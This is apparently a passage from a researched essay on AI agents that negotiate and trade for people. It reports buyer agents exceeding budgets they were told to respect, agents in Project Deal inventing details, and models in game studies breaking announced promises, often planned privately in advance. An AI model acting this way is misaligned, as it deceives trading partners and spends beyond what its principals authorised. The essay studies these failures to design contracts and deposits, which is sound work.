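| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
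|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The weakest models exceeded their budgets most often, but the best bargainer, o3, did so more often than GPT-4o-mini, which closed few deals. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary shopping, since no model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. With such generous budgets, some buyers instead told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

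When a buying agent exceeds its budget, the effect depends on what the budget represents. If it is the balance of an account, the payment fails and the seller goes unpaid. If it is only a spending cap, the payment may go through, and the principal pays more than it authorized. Zhu and colleagues did not simulate payment, so their figures don't separate the two cases.

Ordinary software can prevent both outcomes by checking the price against the limit before the agent accepts. A seller that waits for the money to reach escrow loses only a few messages.

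A seller that agrees to a price below its cost can still deliver, but it has a reason not to. If the dataset seller accepts 50 for work that costs 60, it avoids a loss of 10 by pulling out before starting.

### Deals that people had to honour

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack, an office messaging service, without asking them to approve anything. In the market whose deals were to be carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

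One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and the two people went through with it. While arranging that outing, the agents invented details, and one claimed it had just moved house. If an agent had invented a detail about a snowboard's condition, the snowboard's owner would have been unable to deliver what the agent had promised.

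Project Deal shows that people will honour deals they never saw, at least in friendly conditions. The average deal was worth about $22, and the other party was a colleague. Buyers could not withhold payment because Anthropic handled the money. Everyone had a budget of $100 and received the balance afterwards as a gift card, so someone who bought a bicycle for $65 and sold nothing would get $35. Sellers could have kept their goods, but Anthropic's main account does not include the number of deals that fell through.

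### Promises in games

Games with fixed payoffs make it easier to see when an agent breaks its word. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains 3. If one diner promises to order it but orders the expensive dish instead, that diner gains 6.8 and the other four gain 1.8 each. If all five do this, each gains only 2.

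In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games of this kind, each played once. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That average is a poor estimate of how often agents would cheat a trading partner. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves, told the models to maximise their own outcome and set no penalty for departing from an announcement. Some departures also hurt nobody. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where at least one player must bear a cost for the group, a second volunteer can withdraw without harming the others. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to benefit themselves by departing without harming the group,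 and 38.4% of the opportunities to benefit themselves by departing at the group's expense.

In a second experiment, the models made their own promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round the agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted one another. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

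| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member | 96.7%, in the Diner's Dilemma |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, in the Volunteer's Dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when sharing a fishing lake | 98.6%, when choosing whether to visit a bar that might be crowded |

A buyer therefore can't rely on a single honesty score for a model in every deal. A broken announcement also doesn't always cause a loss. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had kept their word.

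The reverse also happened when Claude and GPT agents dined together. They began by promising to order cheaply and then ordered the expensive dish. By the fourth round, they truthfully said they would order the expensive dish. The breach rate had fallen to zero and trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each agent still gained only 2. Agents in a real market might similarly learn to keep their promises by promising very little.

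Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to rely on what the others said. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though every agent could see which agents had broken their agreements.

In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had already written over 90% of the breaches into their private plans. However, a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

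### Adding a contract

Before language models became common negotiators, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied binding contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. In games where every agent can see the full state of play and the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the best result for the group. In experiments, the paper's training method also led the agents to high joint payoffs.

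Those agents learned from rewards during training, so a penalty for breach could change how they behaved later. A language model is usually already trained and only reads about the penalty, but it can write its own terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that agents in earlier work could bargain over only one setting of a fixed contract.

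Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, offer the broadest comparison of ways to support cooperation between language models. They ran six models through four games in every combination, recording more than 50,000 decisions. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice in either case. This is the same condition as for collateral when the program always detects a breach. In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

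The researchers also tested a mediator, a program that plays for any player who delegates to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. In other versions, the same two players met repeatedly, or players changed partners and could see each new partner's record. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch to better-earning models |
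|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| New partners, with their own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost always. Contracts and mediators helped most. The scores measure payoffs, not broken promises, so they aren't directly comparable with the 56.6% in the announcement study.

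The agents' contracts were sometimes faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. The results were worse in a trust game, where one player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, much as a buyer pays and a seller delivers. For every model except Claude, only 50–67% of proposals in this game would have supported cooperation. Two agents trading a dataset might do better with a standard contract that someone has already checked.

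Wyse and colleagues designed a game with a longer gap between agreement and performance. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each has 14 chips of one colour, so they may need to cover each other's moves with their own chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over; otherwise it scores nothing. In the basic version, a player can promise to cover a future move and then refuse when the time comes.

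Under one kind of contract, a program takes the promised chip automatically, so a player that still has the chip can't refuse. A player that has already spent the chip scores zero for the whole game. A player that takes the shortest route and keeps its other chips would otherwise score 70, so it would lose all 70 points for failing to supply a chip worth 5. This penalty gives each player a strong reason to keep enough chips in reserve, but it could also wipe out the score of a player that merely miscounted.

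Another contract helps when only one player needs the other. Suppose red can finish alone and blue needs one red chip. Red loses 5 points by giving up the chip, so blue could promise red 10 of the 20 points blue earns for finishing. Without enforcement, blue could reach the goal and keep all 20. The contract transfers the 10 points automatically. Across six models, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts negotiated by the agents themselves could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

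### Does a deposit deter a language model?

The theory of collateral assumes that a party compares what it would gain from a breach with the deposit it would lose. *CoopEval* offers evidence that recent models can make this comparison. Models that nearly always defected without a contract mostly cooperated under one, and their written reasoning most often cited their own payoff and the other player's best response.

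The repeated games also fit the theory, but only weakly test it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round if its partner stops cooperating, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the chance of another round is 0.5 or higher. Tewolde and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and found little difference, as expected, since all three are above that threshold. A value below it, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

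Other results fit less well. When players changed partners each round, models cooperated more when the future was shorter and they had less future business to protect. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A seller would have little reason to protect its reputation if buyers' agents treated it that way. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but then chose at random instead, to "stay unpredictable".

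Models also make choices that bring them no benefit. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, models departed from what they had announced 19.3% of the time when doing so could leave both the model and the group no better off. Some of these departures may have been failed gambles, but an agent that breaks a promise without gaining from it may do so despite a deposit. In the bargaining experiment, buyers' agents exceeded budgets they had been instructed to respect, and an agent could also overlook a deposit stated in its instructions.

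A deposit may still influence the principal even if the agent ignores it, because a company whose agent forfeits 60 can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch models or stop using it. The last column of the *CoopEval* table reports a simulation of this kind of pressure, in which models that earn more gradually replace the others. With contracts, the average payoff rose from 0.80 to almost 1. Without any arrangement, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the few cooperative agents were replaced.

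The simulation assumes that users can tell which model serves them better, but in Anthropic's experiment they often couldn't. Besides the real market, Anthropic ran two trial markets in which some agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A forfeited deposit is easier to notice than a slightly worse price, but only if the principal checks the account, and someone who lets an agent make hundreds of small deals may not.

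None of these experiments varies the deposit while keeping the rest of the deal the same. Researchers could do this simply with the dataset sale, using deposits of 0, 30, 55, 65 and 120. Once the buyer has paid, the seller saves 60 by not delivering. If the program always detects a breach, an agent that weighs the costs should start delivering somewhere between 55 and 65. If the program detects only half of breaches, 65 should no longer be enough, but 120 should just be enough. If delivery rose gradually with the deposit, that would show that some agents need much more than the theory suggests. If delivery did not change with the deposit, the deposit would only compensate the buyer, who would then need the full 100.

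By December 2026, developers had released stronger successors to the models in these studies, so simple errors are likely to become rarer. In the bargaining experiment, Qwen2.5 14B exceeded its budget less than half as often as the 7B version, and in the Microsoft market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood tricks that fooled GPT-4o. But those tricks were fixed texts, and dishonest sellers can use stronger models to write better ones.

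Greater capability is less likely to stop agents from breaking promises when they gain by it. Without contracts, GPT-4o, the oldest model in *CoopEval*, cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models almost never did. With contracts, it had the lowest score of the six. One old model is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that newer agents may need enforcement more and respond to it better. All three game studies told the models to pursue their own payoff, so a principal who tells its agent to keep its word may see fewer breaches than these experiments found.
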